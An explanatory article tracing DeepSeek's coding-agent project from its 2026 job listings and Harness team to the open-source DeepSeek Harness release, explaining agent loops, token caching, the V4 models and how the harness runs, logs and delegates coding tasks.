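# DeepSeek's coding agent, from the "DeepSeek Code" job listings to DeepSeek Harness

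## What a coding agent is and where DeepSeek stood in spring 2026

DeepSeek Harness is a free, open-source coding agent that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released on 13 August 2026. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands repeatedly until a software task is done. DeepSeek began the project in May 2026 to compete with two American products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The company already had a model that could do this work, but no agent of its own to offer developers.

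### The model and the harness

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. It can rewrite a broken function, but it cannot open the file, save the repair, or run the tests. A programmer who uses a chat window does all of that by hand, pasting code in and error messages back. Hmbown's *CodeWhale*, the documentation for an agent built around DeepSeek's models, says that a model "answers a question" while an agent "finishes a task." In an agent, the harness does the work the programmer did by hand. The harness is everything in the agent except the model: the tools, the memory, the permissions, the loop that calls the model, and the interface where the user types.

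Suppose a developer types that the invoice filter drops the last day of every month. The harness sends the model that message with standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to take an action, such as searching the project for the word "invoice". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the text and sends everything back. Next the model requests a file, then a change to one line, then a test run. A test fails, so the harness adds the error message to the text, and the model tries again. This cycle, called the agent loop, ends when a reply contains no tool call, and the harness shows that reply to the developer.

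Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word, and providers bill by the token. The context window is the most tokens a model can take in at once. Agents fill it quickly. Hugging Face, the platform where DeepSeek publishes its models, explained in its article *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that every tool result is added to the context, and the model has to process each later token against everything before it.

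The model also keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to send the whole history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 200,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the harness has sent 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 200,000, or about 10.1 million tokens, about 98 percent of which are repeats.

Providers partly offset this by charging less for cached input, which is text they have already processed in an earlier request. They store the intermediate results and reuse them when a new request opens with the same text. On the price list that Hmbown gave in late May 2026, cached input for DeepSeek's larger model cost 1/120 as much as fresh input. The match must run unbroken from the first token, so if a harness puts the current time at the top of its instructions or edits an old message, everything after the change is billed as fresh input.

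A subagent is a second agent that the main agent starts for part of a task, which can save both time and context. In CodeWhale, each subagent starts with a fresh context and its own tools, works in the background, and returns a summary of its findings, the files it changed and any risks. The main agent reads the summary and can look up passages of the full transcript if needed, so a long search adds little to the main conversation.

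### Claude Code and Codex

OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex in April 2025, going by *Codex CLI at One Year* (2026). Anthropic made Claude Code generally available the following month. According to the research firm Sacra, Claude Code runs in the terminal (the window where programmers type commands), inside code editors, and in cloud sessions. A developer can work alongside it or hand over a task and come back later. Companies often use coding agents for routine work. OpenAI's *Scaling Codex to enterprises worldwide* (2026) reports, for example, that the airline Virgin Atlantic used Codex to extend its automated tests and the finance company Ramp used it to speed up code review. In May, OpenAI (2026) added incident response, which means dealing with systems that have failed, to the list of uses.

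By then these tools were big businesses. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said Claude Code's run-rate revenue was more than $2.5 billion, over twice the figure at the start of the year. Run-rate revenue is an annual projection, typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). Claude Code accounted for about 18 percent of Anthropic's $14 billion total run-rate revenue. Anthropic also cited an estimate that Claude Code was writing 4 percent of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub, double the share a month earlier.

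OpenAI instead reported that more than 3 million developers a week were using Codex in early April 2026, and more than 4 million two weeks later. We can't tell from these figures which product was ahead, because the two companies chose different measures and Anthropic's came in a fundraising announcement. But the figures do show how fast the market was growing when DeepSeek decided to enter it.

### DeepSeek and the V4 preview

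DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that grew out of the Chinese investment firm High-Flyer. *DeepSeek deep dive* (2026), an online profile, lists High-Flyer as its owner and puts its staff at about 160 in 2025. DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when its reasoning model R1 set off a one-day fall of roughly $600 billion in the chipmaker Nvidia's market value. Its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. The company had been building specialised programming models for years, including DeepSeek-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

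On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of its fourth-generation models in two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, so Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and Flash 13 billion. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, thought Pro was the largest open-weight model yet. Pro is an 865-gigabyte download, far too big for an ordinary laptop, so using it generally meant paying DeepSeek or another host for access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

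Both sizes have a context window of one million tokens. Most Chinese models then stopped at 128,000 to 256,000, according to Song, in *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context V4 model, open-sources system*. The difficulty with a window that long is the cost of looking back through it. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two kinds of layer that alternate through most of the network:

- One kind compresses the stored text by a factor of 4 and then, in Pro, consults only the 1,024 compressed entries that score as most relevant to the current token.
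- The other compresses by a factor of 128 and consults every entry, which at a million tokens means fewer than 8,000.

Both also keep the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed. At full length, Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 percent as much memory for stored text. However, Hugging Face noted that accuracy on a test of finding particular passages in a long text stayed above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but dropped to 0.59 at a million.

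DeepSeek trained V4 for agent work in several stages. It first trained the models on more than 32 trillion tokens of text and added material on agent tasks partway through. It then made separate specialists for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work. Each specialist studied good examples and then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Finally DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists into one model by a method called on-policy distillation, which minimises

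$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ stands for the merged model's probabilities for the next token, $\pi_{E_i}$ for those of specialist $i$, and $w_i$ for the weight on that specialist. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The comparison uses text that the merged model has written, so training moves it toward the specialists on the kind of text it actually produces.

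An agent in training also needs isolated computers, called sandboxes, where it can run commands without doing harm. DeepSeek built a system that manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once and records every command and its result. If a training job stops partway, the system replays the recorded results when the job resumes, because running some commands again would cause errors.

Two further changes affect how the model and harness communicate. Code is full of quotation marks and backslashes, and in the widely used JSON format the model must put a backslash before each one or the harness cannot read the tool call. V4 instead writes tool calls in tags like those of a web page and leaves the text unchanged, which reduces errors according to *DeepSeek-V4*. V4 also keeps its earlier reasoning throughout a conversation that uses tools, whereas V3.2 dropped it whenever the user sent a new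 message and then had to work out again where it was in the task. Some harnesses return tool results to the model as if the user had typed them, and with those V4 may not keep its reasoning at all.

For its coding tests, DeepSeek used an internal harness with two tools, a file editor and a shell for running typed commands. The harness allowed up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context per task. On 30 tasks drawn from its engineers' own work, V4-Pro scored well above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and just below Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for agent coding every day. Of these, 52 percent said it was ready to be their main coding model, and 39 percent leaned towards yes. Employees tend to favor their own company's model, so their complaints are probably more useful than their approval. They said V4-Pro made trivial mistakes,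 misread vague requests and occasionally overthought.

### A model inside other people's tools

DeepSeek could thus run V4 in an agent loop for its own purposes. Outside developers had to bring their own harness, and DeepSeek encouraged them to use Claude Code, which belonged to its competitor Anthropic. In the V4 announcement, DeepSeek (2026) advertised the model's integration with Claude Code and with two open-source agents, OpenClaw and OpenCode. Its documentation also included set-up instructions for Claude Code (*Why DeepSeek V4 matters more for agents than for long context*, 2026). Claude Code sent its requests in Anthropic's format, and DeepSeek ran a web address that accepted them. A developer who pointed Claude Code at that address got Anthropic's harness with DeepSeek's model behind it. DeepSeek earned money on the tokens, while Anthropic controlled the tools, the instructions and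 the interface.

Independent programmers had meanwhile built harnesses specifically for DeepSeek. One of them, *CodeWhale*, was released as open source on 19 January 2026, three months before V4, according to its catalogue entry. It first became popular under the name DeepSeek-TUI, for "text user interface". By 25 May, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed it with 34,232 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks.

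CodeWhale was a full agent that could read and edit files, run shell commands, search the web and manage several subagents. The user chose among three modes: a read-only mode for planning, a normal mode that asked permission before destructive actions, and YOLO, which approved everything. At each turn, CodeWhale saved a snapshot of the project outside the project's own version history so the user could undo the agent's changes. After each edit, it ran a code checker and added any errors to the model's context before the next step. It could also make a quick call to V4-Flash before each turn to decide whether the request needed Flash or Pro, and how much reasoning to use.

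Hmbown listed a working sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can access, only for macOS. On Linux, the software detected the equivalent feature but did not yet enforce its limits, and on Windows it had no sandbox.

Reasonix, another open-source terminal agent, worked only with DeepSeek, because its developers had designed the whole loop to keep the start of each request identical for the cache. It let users review proposed edits before applying them, limited its file tools to the folder where the user started it, and repaired faulty tool calls. Its documentation features one user who sent 435 million input tokens on 1 May 2026. The cache covered 99.82 percent of them, which cut the bill from $61 to about $12. This is a single case that the project chose for advertising, and the comparison overstates Reasonix's advantage, because any harness that only adds to the end of the conversation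 repeats most of its input, as the 100-step example shows, and gets most of the same discount. usewhale, the maker of a similar agent called Whale, advertised a cache rate of 90 percent. Reasonix's developers were franker about the model, and advised people with the hardest reasoning problems to start with Claude.

Wang (2026), in *Insiders*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Jiazi Light Year, gives mostly practical reasons why developers went to this trouble when Claude Code existed. DeepSeek was cheap and available in China, while price, unreliable access, account rules and company compliance policies kept many Chinese developers away from Claude Code. Wang also argues that community projects could go only so far, because their developers could adapt to DeepSeek's model but could not influence how the company trained it or feed failures on real tasks back into that training.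 Open weights weaken this argument a little, since anyone may retrain V4, but few volunteers have the hardware for a model of 1.6 trillion parameters. V4 can also lose its reasoning in the wrong harness, which supports Wang's argument. An outside developer could work around this, but only DeepSeek could design the model and the harness together, and in May it began hiring people to do so.

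## May to early August 2026: the job listings and the new team

On 20 May 2026, Deli Chen, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, announced on X that the company was forming a Harness team in Beijing to build "Code Harness from the ground up". He linked to two job listings, one for a product manager and one for a research and development engineer. He wrote "may be you can call it DeepSeek Code or something like this", followed by "hhh" (typed laughter on the Chinese internet) and three laughing emojis. The news site ForkLog reproduced the post.

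Chen has a master's degree from Peking University and joined DeepSeek in 2023. *China's DeepSeek Starts Hiring for Agent Harness Team* (Liu, 2026) describes him as central to several of the company's research projects and as one of its most visible public figures. Wang also quotes him describing the aim more bluntly, as an answer to Claude Code. Six months earlier, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Chen had said that DeepSeek had given up many side projects and avoided quick returns to concentrate on frontier intelligence. The job listings tie the coding product to the training of the model, which is why DeepSeek does not treat it as another side project.

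### What was already under way

DeepSeek had been hiring for agent work since at least March. *加码Harness人才布局，DeepSeek的AI发展路径由轻转重？* (叶, 2026), an article for China's National Business Daily, lists vacancies from that month for full-stack agent engineers, agent researchers and engineers to plan agent training data.

Cui Tianyi, the head of the Harness team, had also already joined DeepSeek. On 19 May, the day before Chen's post, Chow (2026) reported his arrival in *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*, published in the South China Morning Post. Chow dated it to March from Cui's LinkedIn profile. 唐二僧 (2026), in *崔添翼的“人民战争”*, puts it in February, but Cui's own account is the better evidence. Chow also cited job postings suggesting that the harness team would be a core unit of the company, so Chen was probably publicising vacancies that DeepSeek had already begun to advertise.

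Chow adds that harnesses attracted more attention after the source code of Claude Code leaked in late March. The leak let any competitor read how Anthropic had built its agent, but it probably didn't prompt DeepSeek's project. Cui joined that same month, and companies rarely recruit a department head in a few days.

DeepSeek also had the internal harness in which it had tested V4. That harness had two tools, which is enough to run a benchmark, but it was far from a product that the public could install and trust with their files. Chen's "from the ground up" most plausibly refers to building the public product.

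### The two listings

DeepSeek built both listings around the formula "Model + Harness = Agent". According to Wang, the new staff would help develop a "desktop agent product" from start to finish and "define DeepSeek's understanding of Harness". Liu points out that DeepSeek did not say what form the desktop agent would take. The phrase could mean a program with its own window or one that runs in the terminal.

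The product manager would plan the roadmap and act as the link between researchers, engineers, the open-source community and ordinary users. The Decoder's *Deepseek wants to take on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex* also lists analyzing feedback and building a user community among the duties. DeepSeek wanted someone with long hands-on experience of other companies' agents, and named Claude Code, Cowork, Codex, Cursor, OpenCode, GitHub Copilot, Manus, OpenClaw and Hermes. Applicants also had to understand agent loops, multi-agent systems and context engineering, which means deciding what text the model sees at each step. They had to know the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. DeepSeek also expected experience of "vibe coding", in which a person describes the program they want and lets the model write it, often without reading much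 of the code.

*DeepSeek缺Agent人才缺疯了！负责人各种贴广告*, a Chinese article by the technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), lists the engineer's duties. The engineer would help choose the product's architecture, write the software, work with researchers on new ideas, and talk regularly with the people who train the model. Engineers with the interest and time could also look after the user community. 叶 gives the entry requirements as a bachelor's degree, good Chinese and two years of software development, though DeepSeek would relax the experience requirement for strong applicants. Applicants also had to be heavy users of agents.

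In June DeepSeek added a third, more academic job, Harness researcher. It required a master's degree, substantial publications and two years of research, again with exceptions for outstanding candidates. The topics included long-term memory, context management, teams of agents, and agents that improve themselves. The researcher would also design benchmarks and decide how to label the data for them. DeepSeek evidently thought the harness still needed research, and that copying Anthropic's engineering would not be enough.

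### What the press made of them

The Decoder presented "Deepseek Code" as the project's working title, although the name had come with the words "or something like this" and three laughing emojis. A month later, in *DeepSeek’s Harness team races to recruit talent in booming AI agent market*, Chang wrote more cautiously, saying only that Chen had hinted at a possible product of that name. DeepSeek's listing for the engineer referred to "DeepSeek's Harness product", which was very close to the final name, DeepSeek Harness.

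Most reports also described a coding agent to rival Claude Code, which was reasonable because Chen had said so himself. But the listings described a desktop agent, and four of the nine products applicants had to know (Cowork, Manus, OpenClaw and Hermes) are agents for general work, not specifically for programming. Someone who read only the listings could have expected an office assistant. Wang came closest to the listings' wording, arguing that DeepSeek wanted the whole layer between its model and people's work, with a code assistant as only one part of it.

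None of Wang, Liu or The Decoder predicted that DeepSeek would release the software for free with its source code. The product manager's listed duties towards the open-source community were a hint, but a company can seek support from open-source developers and still sell a closed product.

### The case for building the model and the harness together

DeepSeek asked both the engineer and the researcher to work with the model-training team on what it called the co-evolution of the model and the harness. Wang thinks this co-evolution is the main point of the project. Usually, a research team trains a model and a product team then builds something with it. Wang argues that with agents, the product also becomes an environment for training the next model.

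In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an agent to rename a function throughout a large project but to leave one folder alone, because another program generates the files in it. The job is long enough to fill the context window, so the harness has the model replace the early part of the conversation with a summary, and the model omits the warning about the folder. An hour later the agent edits the generated files and the project stops working.

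To the developer this may look like a badly designed product. Wang gives the faulty compression of a long context as an example of a failure that really lies in the model. People who control only the harness can work around it, for instance by copying every user message into the summary word for word. People who also train the model can use the failure itself:

1. They restore the project to its state before the task and put it in a sandbox.
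2. They give the model the same request, with little enough context that it has to summarise.
3. They let it try many times, and a program checks each result. The tests must pass, and the files in the protected folder must not have changed.
4. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did in the successful attempts, including the way it wrote its summaries.

With enough varied cases like this, the next model should get better in general at keeping instructions through a summary, and the harness team could then remove its workaround.

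The other gain is that the model can practise with the tools it will use. One harness may offer an editing tool that takes a passage of old text and its replacement, while another requires line numbers. A model trained on one will make more mistakes with the other. If the same company makes the model and the harness, the model can practise with the real tools, including their real names and error messages, millions of times in training. The harness team can also drop a tool that the model keeps misusing. V4 had already lost its reasoning in some outside harnesses, which showed how much the model and the harness depend on each other.

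But a model that fits one harness closely may do worse in others, and DeepSeek was selling V4 to people who used it in Claude Code and OpenCode. Training in several harnesses reduces that risk but gives up some of the benefit. The method is also slow, because a new model takes months, while a programmer can patch a harness in an afternoon. And it depends on the automatic check in step 3. DeepSeek's own staff had complained that V4-Pro misread vague requests, and it is hard to test automatically whether a model has understood what a vague request meant.

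The source of the failures used in training also matters. In the engineer's listing, DeepSeek named "internal real tasks", meaning its own employees' work, as the source of feedback for training. These tasks are easy to collect and avoid the problem of using customers' private code. But people who build language models don't run into the same problems as someone maintaining a hospital's booking system. The researcher's listing in June was broader and mentioned real-world tasks and analysis of user feedback, but DeepSeek did not say it would train on users' code.

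Wang does not measure how much it helps to develop the model and harness together. The argument is still a good one for DeepSeek's advantage over community projects such as CodeWhale. It is a weaker argument that DeepSeek can beat Claude Code or Codex, because Anthropic and OpenAI also make both the model and the harness, and had already been doing so for a year.

### Cui Tianyi and the shortage of staff

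Cui studied computer science at Zhejiang University, which DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng also attended, and won six gold medals in Asian regional rounds of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. He then spent nearly nine years as a developer and researcher at Jane Street, an American trading firm known for its software, and in 2022 co-founded a Hong Kong trading company, TSY Capital.

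凌 (2026), in *Harness正式浮出水面，DeepSeek不再只做模型*, interprets the appointment as a judgement that agents now fail more because of poor systems engineering than because of weak models. Like trading software, an agent has to run without supervision, log everything it does and recover when something breaks. This is a sensible guess about DeepSeek's motives, but DeepSeek also grew out of an investment firm, so it may simply have hired from an industry it knew.

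On the weekend of 20 and 21 June, Cui complained on X that his new department had large ambitions and far too few people. "I interview candidates every day and post recruitment ads across various platforms," he wrote, in Chang's translation. By then he had been recruiting for a month. The jobs were now open in Hangzhou as well as Beijing, and interns could apply to be engineers or researchers. 李 (2026), in *DeepSeek急急急缺人！外国人也要*, also reports that Cui responded to a rumour that DeepSeek would not take foreigners by saying it had no such rule, but that staff had to be able to work in Chinese, just as American companies expect people to work in English.

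This shortage was partly predictable. DeepSeek wanted people who could do research, write production software and judge a product, in a field that had hardly existed two years before. Bai Shuo, a computer scientist, told Ye that the technology was changing so fast that very few people had the relevant skills.

DeepSeek did have the money to compete for them. It had just raised about 51 billion yuan, a little over $7 billion, in its first round of outside funding, from investors including the internet companies Tencent, JD.com and NetEase and the battery maker CATL. According to 李, who cites the American news outlet The Information, Liang had a clause added to the terms that barred investors from hiring away DeepSeek's employees or backing companies they started. On 25 June DeepSeek announced plans to at least double the size of every department. By early August it was negotiating another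 round at a valuation of around $70 billion before the new money, up from nearly $60 billion, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s DeepSeek beefs up agentic AI with ‘harness’ tests*, a summary of South China Morning Post reporting.

Liu's article of 21 May already mentions observers who connected the coding project with this fundraising. The money can explain the pace of summer hiring, but it explains the start of the project less well, because Cui had joined in March and The Information did not report the round as complete until 16 June. DeepSeek was also spending on much else, including engineers to plan very large data centres, and 李 gives no figure for the Harness team's size or its share of the spending.

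### "Deep Code" in July

In early July some Chinese readers had reason to think that the product was already out. On 6 July the technology site IT Home (IT之家) published *DeepSeek有了属于自己的“Claude Code”工具，Deep Code开源 AI 编程助手上线* (2026), whose headline means that DeepSeek now had its own "Claude Code" tool. Deep Code was an open-source coding agent for V4. It ran in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, saved conversations by project, and let users set how much reasoning the model did. DeepSeek had recently listed it in its official API documentation.

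DeepSeek had not made it. The link at the end of IT Home's article leads to a repository belonging to a developer or group called lessweb, while DeepSeek publishes its code under the account deepseek-ai. Ecosyste.ms (2026) dates the repository to 28 April, four days after the V4 preview and three weeks before Chen announced that DeepSeek was looking for people to build a harness. The repository's homepage is on a separate site, vegamo, and its installation package also carries the vegamo name.

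The mistake was to assume that a tool listed in DeepSeek's documentation belonged to DeepSeek. The same documentation had included instructions for using V4 in Claude Code, which is Anthropic's product. The name added to the confusion because "Deep Code" is very close to "DeepSeek Code", the name in Chen's joke. Verdent, which makes coding software, also counted at least three unrelated GitHub projects named some variation of "DeepCode CLI". Deep Code was fairly small, with 1,124 GitHub stars in early June, when CodeWhale had more than 34,000.

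### The call for testers

By then DeepSeek was using its actual harness internally. *120万星！开发者排队“投简历”，DeepSeek一条内测帖，变成了Agent开源大摸底* (2026), from 智东西 (Zhidx), reports that DeepSeek had run its benchmark tests of the final V4-Flash on the harness. DeepSeek opened that model to API users on 31 July, but the harness was not ready for the public. DeepSeek had earlier said that the harness would arrive with the final V4, according to 鞭牛士's *DeepSeek Harness启动内测，面向开源开发者开放招募* (2026).

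On the evening of 1 August, Cui asked on X for people to test it. He wanted developers who had helped to build or maintain open-source agent projects, and asked them to send their GitHub name and an example of their work. Many replied publicly under his post, presenting coding agents, memory systems, security tools and ways of evaluating agents. By 11:30 on the morning of 3 August, a developer who kept a list had counted 769 applicants and 712 different repositories. The repositories had more than 1.2 million stars in total, though a few famous projects could account for most of them. The list does not show how many applicants DeepSeek accepted.

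鞭牛士 also describes recruitment screenshots that had circulated earlier. According to these, DeepSeek picked testers from small chat groups and made them sign a confidentiality agreement. Anyone who leaked would risk losing their place in later tests and their chances of working with the company. If the screenshots are genuine, a smaller test may have begun before Cui's public call. The confidentiality agreement would also help explain why outsiders still knew so little about a product that hundreds of developers had volunteered to try.

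The public test can't have lasted long, because DeepSeek released the software on 13 August, twelve days after Cui's post. His new testers had time to report faults but hardly enough to change the design. DeepSeek presented the release as a preview for developers of agent harnesses, which makes it easier to understand why Cui chose people who build agents instead of ordinary programmers.

Outsiders were guessing at DeepSeek's plans until the release. By 11 August someone had noticed that the "DeepSeek Harness team" had registered an official account on the messaging service WeChat. 凌 thought the harness was the start of a new business in which customers would pay for finished work, such as a repaired bug, rather than for tokens. On the day of the release, Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek Agent Exposed! An Affordable Agent for Everyone?* (2026) still left open whether DeepSeek would bring out a programming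 agent like Claude Code or a more general one for the desktop.

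## August 2026: how DeepSeek Harness runs a coding task

DeepSeek released version 0.1 of DeepSeek Harness on the evening of 13 August 2026, Beijing time. The final version of V4-Pro had come out about half a day earlier, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek Harness震撼开源* (机器之心, 2026). DeepSeek wrote the harness in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and published the source code under the MIT licence, so anyone may use, change or sell it if they keep the copyright notice. The download contains no language model, so users enter an API key from DeepSeek or another provider and pay that provider for tokens.

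One command downloads and starts the harness on any computer with Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The harness then serves a web page that only that computer can open. The developer works in that page while the harness reads files and runs commands on the computer. The model usually runs on the provider's servers.

DeepSeek called the release a developer preview and warned in capital letters that later versions would break compatibility. In early September the current version was still a release candidate, 0.1.1-rc.2, according to *DeepSeek Harness Review* (Fidanov, 2026).

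### How it differed from the expected "DeepSeek Code"

DeepSeek aimed the release at people who build agents, and advertised how many of its parts they could replace. Most of the press had expected a finished programming assistant that would compete directly with Claude Code. DeepSeek Harness also opened in a browser, while programmers know Claude Code mainly as a terminal program. Fidanov reports that DeepSeek had a terminal interface but removed it from the repository the week before launch. Outside developers published replacements in less than a week.

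The technology outlet APPSO tried the harness before its release. In 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek Harness 来了，它不想做下一个Codex* ("DeepSeek Harness is here, and it doesn't want to be the next Codex"), APPSO found the usual features of a local agent: projects, long tasks, web search and several agents working together. But it thought "DeepSeek's Codex" was too narrow a description, because users could also define their own kinds of agent, reconstruct old sessions and add plugins.

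The August version of Harness is closer to Claude Code than to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Standard, the mode with the full toolset, was a coding agent with shells and file-editing tools. TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) compared Harness with Cowork instead. That comparison fits the browser window, with its list of folders and conversations, and the May job listings, in which DeepSeek had named Cowork. DeepSeek also put everyday tasks ahead of coding on its later product page.

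### A failing test, from request to finished change

Suppose a small project has a function called `label` that returns an item's display name. It should return "Untitled" when the name is blank, but it returns the blank name, so a test fails. This example run is invented, but its last edit appears on DeepSeek's product page, and the order of events follows a description of the harness's architecture on the programming site Habr.

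The developer opens the project folder, chooses a model and Standard mode, allows the agent to change files in the folder, and types "The label test fails. Fix it." This message starts a turn, which lasts until the agent finishes responding. A turn consists of steps, each of which includes one request to the model, the tool calls in its reply, and the results of those calls.

The first request contains the usual standing instructions and tool descriptions, along with any instructions the project keeps in files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The harness adds a note on the current situation, including the rules for the folder and the available skills, and then the developer's message. This request does not include any of the project's code.

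| Step | Tool call in the model's reply | Result that the harness sends back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests in the shell | One failure: for an empty name the test expected "Untitled" and got nothing |
| 2 | Read `src/label.ts` | The function, which returns the name unchanged |
| 3 | Edit the function to return "Untitled" if the name is empty | Confirmation of the edit |
| 4 | Run the tests | The empty name passes, but a name made of three spaces fails |
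| 5 | Edit the function to remove surrounding spaces first | Confirmation of the edit |
| 6 | Run the tests | All tests pass |
| 7 | None, only a short explanation for the developer | Nothing, and the turn ends |

The model's first fix failed because JavaScript does not treat a string of three spaces as empty. The finished function is:

```ts
function label(name: string) {
  const text = name.trim();
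  return text || 'Untitled';
}
```

At step 3, after the harness receives the tool call, plugins can inspect the edit and reject it, for instance because a company forbids changes to certain files. The harness then applies the user's permission settings and passes the edit to whichever component handles files. That component may write to the local disk or to a remote machine, and the model uses the same editing tool either way. Plugins can then process the result, for example to remove a password, before the harness records it and includes it in the next request.

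At step 4 the test fails, but the command itself ran, so the harness does not treat the failure as its own error. The model has to work out what to do next from the command's output. The loop ends at step 7 because the model's reply contains no tool call. The end of a turn therefore shows only that the model has stopped calling tools. If the model had stopped after step 3 and said the bug was fixed, the turn would have ended the same way, with the bug only half repaired.

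Throughout the turn, the harness writes to the session log, an append-only record of everything the model was shown and did. It logs the start of the turn, the developer's message and the added context, then the model's reasoning, reply, tool calls and results for each step. By the end of this example, the log contains seven replies, six tool calls and six results. In a sample on DeepSeek's product page, the entry for a command that printed one line includes its start time to the millisecond and its duration of 34 milliseconds.

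### The four modes

Standard mode gives the model the full set of tools, while minimal mode leaves only a shell and a file editor. Those are enough for the `label` repair, since the model can read the file and run the tests through the shell. Minimal mode has no web search, skills, planning or subagents, and it can't shorten a conversation that has grown too long. DeepSeek uses this mode to test models, because with so few tools the score depends less on the harness.

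Code mode offers the same tools as Standard, but the model calls them from a program that it writes in TypeScript. Imagine that the developer wants to know which of 40 pages in a public bug tracker mention blank labels. In Standard mode the model asks for each page with a separate tool call, and the harness puts the full text of every page into the context. In Code mode the model can write something like this, with the names simplified:

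```ts
const found = [];
for (const url of reportPages) {
  const page = await tools.fetch(url);
  if (page.includes("blank label")) found.push(url);
}
return found;
```

The harness runs the program and returns only the list of matching addresses. If each page is 2,000 tokens long, Standard mode adds 80,000 tokens to the context. If the model asks for the pages one at a time, resending the growing history brings the total input to about 1.6 million tokens. The program and its output take a few hundred tokens.

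The saving is smaller for work on local files, because a model in Standard mode can write a shell command that searches them all at once. Code mode lets it do the same with tools that are not shell commands. However, the model doesn't see the pages as the program reads them. A person would notice that one report has "empty title" where the others have "blank label". The program above would skip that report, and its output would not show the model that anything was missing.

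Creator mode is for changing the harness itself. The model can inspect the running system, test a plugin in memory and combine plugins into a new mode. DeepSeek's product page shows the model building and installing a floating timer in 5 minutes and 24 seconds, though companies tend to choose demonstrations that worked.

### One record for resuming, forking, searching and replaying

DeepSeek Harness builds each request to the model from its log, a rule that Habr gives as "Model-visible means logged". Before step 5 of the example, the harness uses the recorded events to assemble the conversation that the model will receive. According to *DeepSeek Harness vs Claude Code in 2026* (Varshisth, 2026), it then checks that the outgoing request matches what the log would produce.

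This makes the four functions fairly simple. To resume a session after the developer closes the browser, the harness rereads the events and continues from the last one. To fork a session, it starts a second one from the events up to a chosen point. The developer could fork the `label` session after step 2 and ask for a different repair without losing the first conversation. The log records the conversation but not the state of the folder, so it is sensible to check that the files on disk match the point of the fork. Search looks through the same events, and a screen called Trajectory displays them by source, including context that an ordinary chat window hides.

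Replay is mainly useful to people who work on the harness. Varshisth found that DeepSeek stores recorded sessions with its automated tests. A stand-in for the model gives the recorded replies in order, and the test checks whether the harness produces the same events as before. If a programmer accidentally breaks the editing tool, the new events differ from the old ones and the test fails. Unlike a test with a real model, this one needs no API key and gives the same result each time. It can't show whether the model would make better decisions with the changed harness, because the decisions come from the recording.

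### Context, skills and planning

The `label` task would use a tiny part of V4's million-token window. On a job lasting hours, the conversation may outgrow the window, or become expensive long before that. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. Claude Code does this automatically, and Anthropic's developer kit then sends programs built on it a message marking where the summary begins.

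Compaction can still lose an instruction, as in the earlier rename example, but an append-only log should make the loss easier to find. The original instruction stays in the log after the model stops receiving it, so a developer can compare it with the summary.

The harness can also put too much into the context. Many projects keep identical copies of their instructions in AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md so that different agents can find them. Varshisth found that DeepSeek Harness reads both files and sends the model the same text twice.

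Skills help keep instructions out of the context until the model needs them. A skill is a folder with written instructions for one kind of work, sometimes with scripts. At first, the model gets only a list of the available skills. In DeepSeek's timer demonstration, it loads the full instructions for plugin development before it starts writing. It would not load them for the `label` repair, so that skill would take up only the few tokens of its list entry. Claude Code handles skills the same way and also keeps the instructions in a file named SKILL.md.

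Planning is a separate part too. 机器之心 lists a plan mode among the packages in the repository, and Habr also lists parts for long-term goals, background jobs and fixed workflows. A user can get some of the benefit of planning by asking for it. When Fidanov told the agent to explain its approach before writing code, it did some research, then stopped twice to ask him multiple-choice questions about what he wanted.

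### Claude Code and Codex as subagents

DeepSeek Harness can start its own subagents and records their scheduling in the session log. By the end of August it could also use two rival products, Claude Code and Codex, as subagents. This is an odd choice, and probably the clearest difference between the release and the "DeepSeek Code" that people had expected.

Neither is active by default. Hightower, who writes a newsletter on harness engineering, found an August change in the repository that removed both from the base bundle, the set of plugins a normal installation loads. To use either one, a user has to install its package and restart the harness.

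According to Fidanov, DeepSeek Harness delegates to Claude Code through a package that includes its own copy of Anthropic's software and ignores any copy already on the computer. The user has to be logged in to Anthropic, and Claude Code runs with that account and the user's normal settings. DeepSeek Harness changes only the permission setting. One useful configuration lets Claude Code read the project and write a plan but not carry it out, so the developer can get a plan from an expensive model and have a cheaper one do the work.

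The subagent receives a written task and the location of the folder, but none of the earlier conversation. If the main agent has spent 30 steps finding out that a bug appears only on Windows, it has to include that in the task. If it sends only "fix the bug we found", Claude Code has to repeat the investigation at Anthropic's prices. To save money, Fidanov recommends using an open-weight model for most of the work and Claude Code for the hardest parts. He was writing for DeepInfra, which sells access to open-weight models, and he did not measure the saving. It would depend largely on how well the main agent writes the task.

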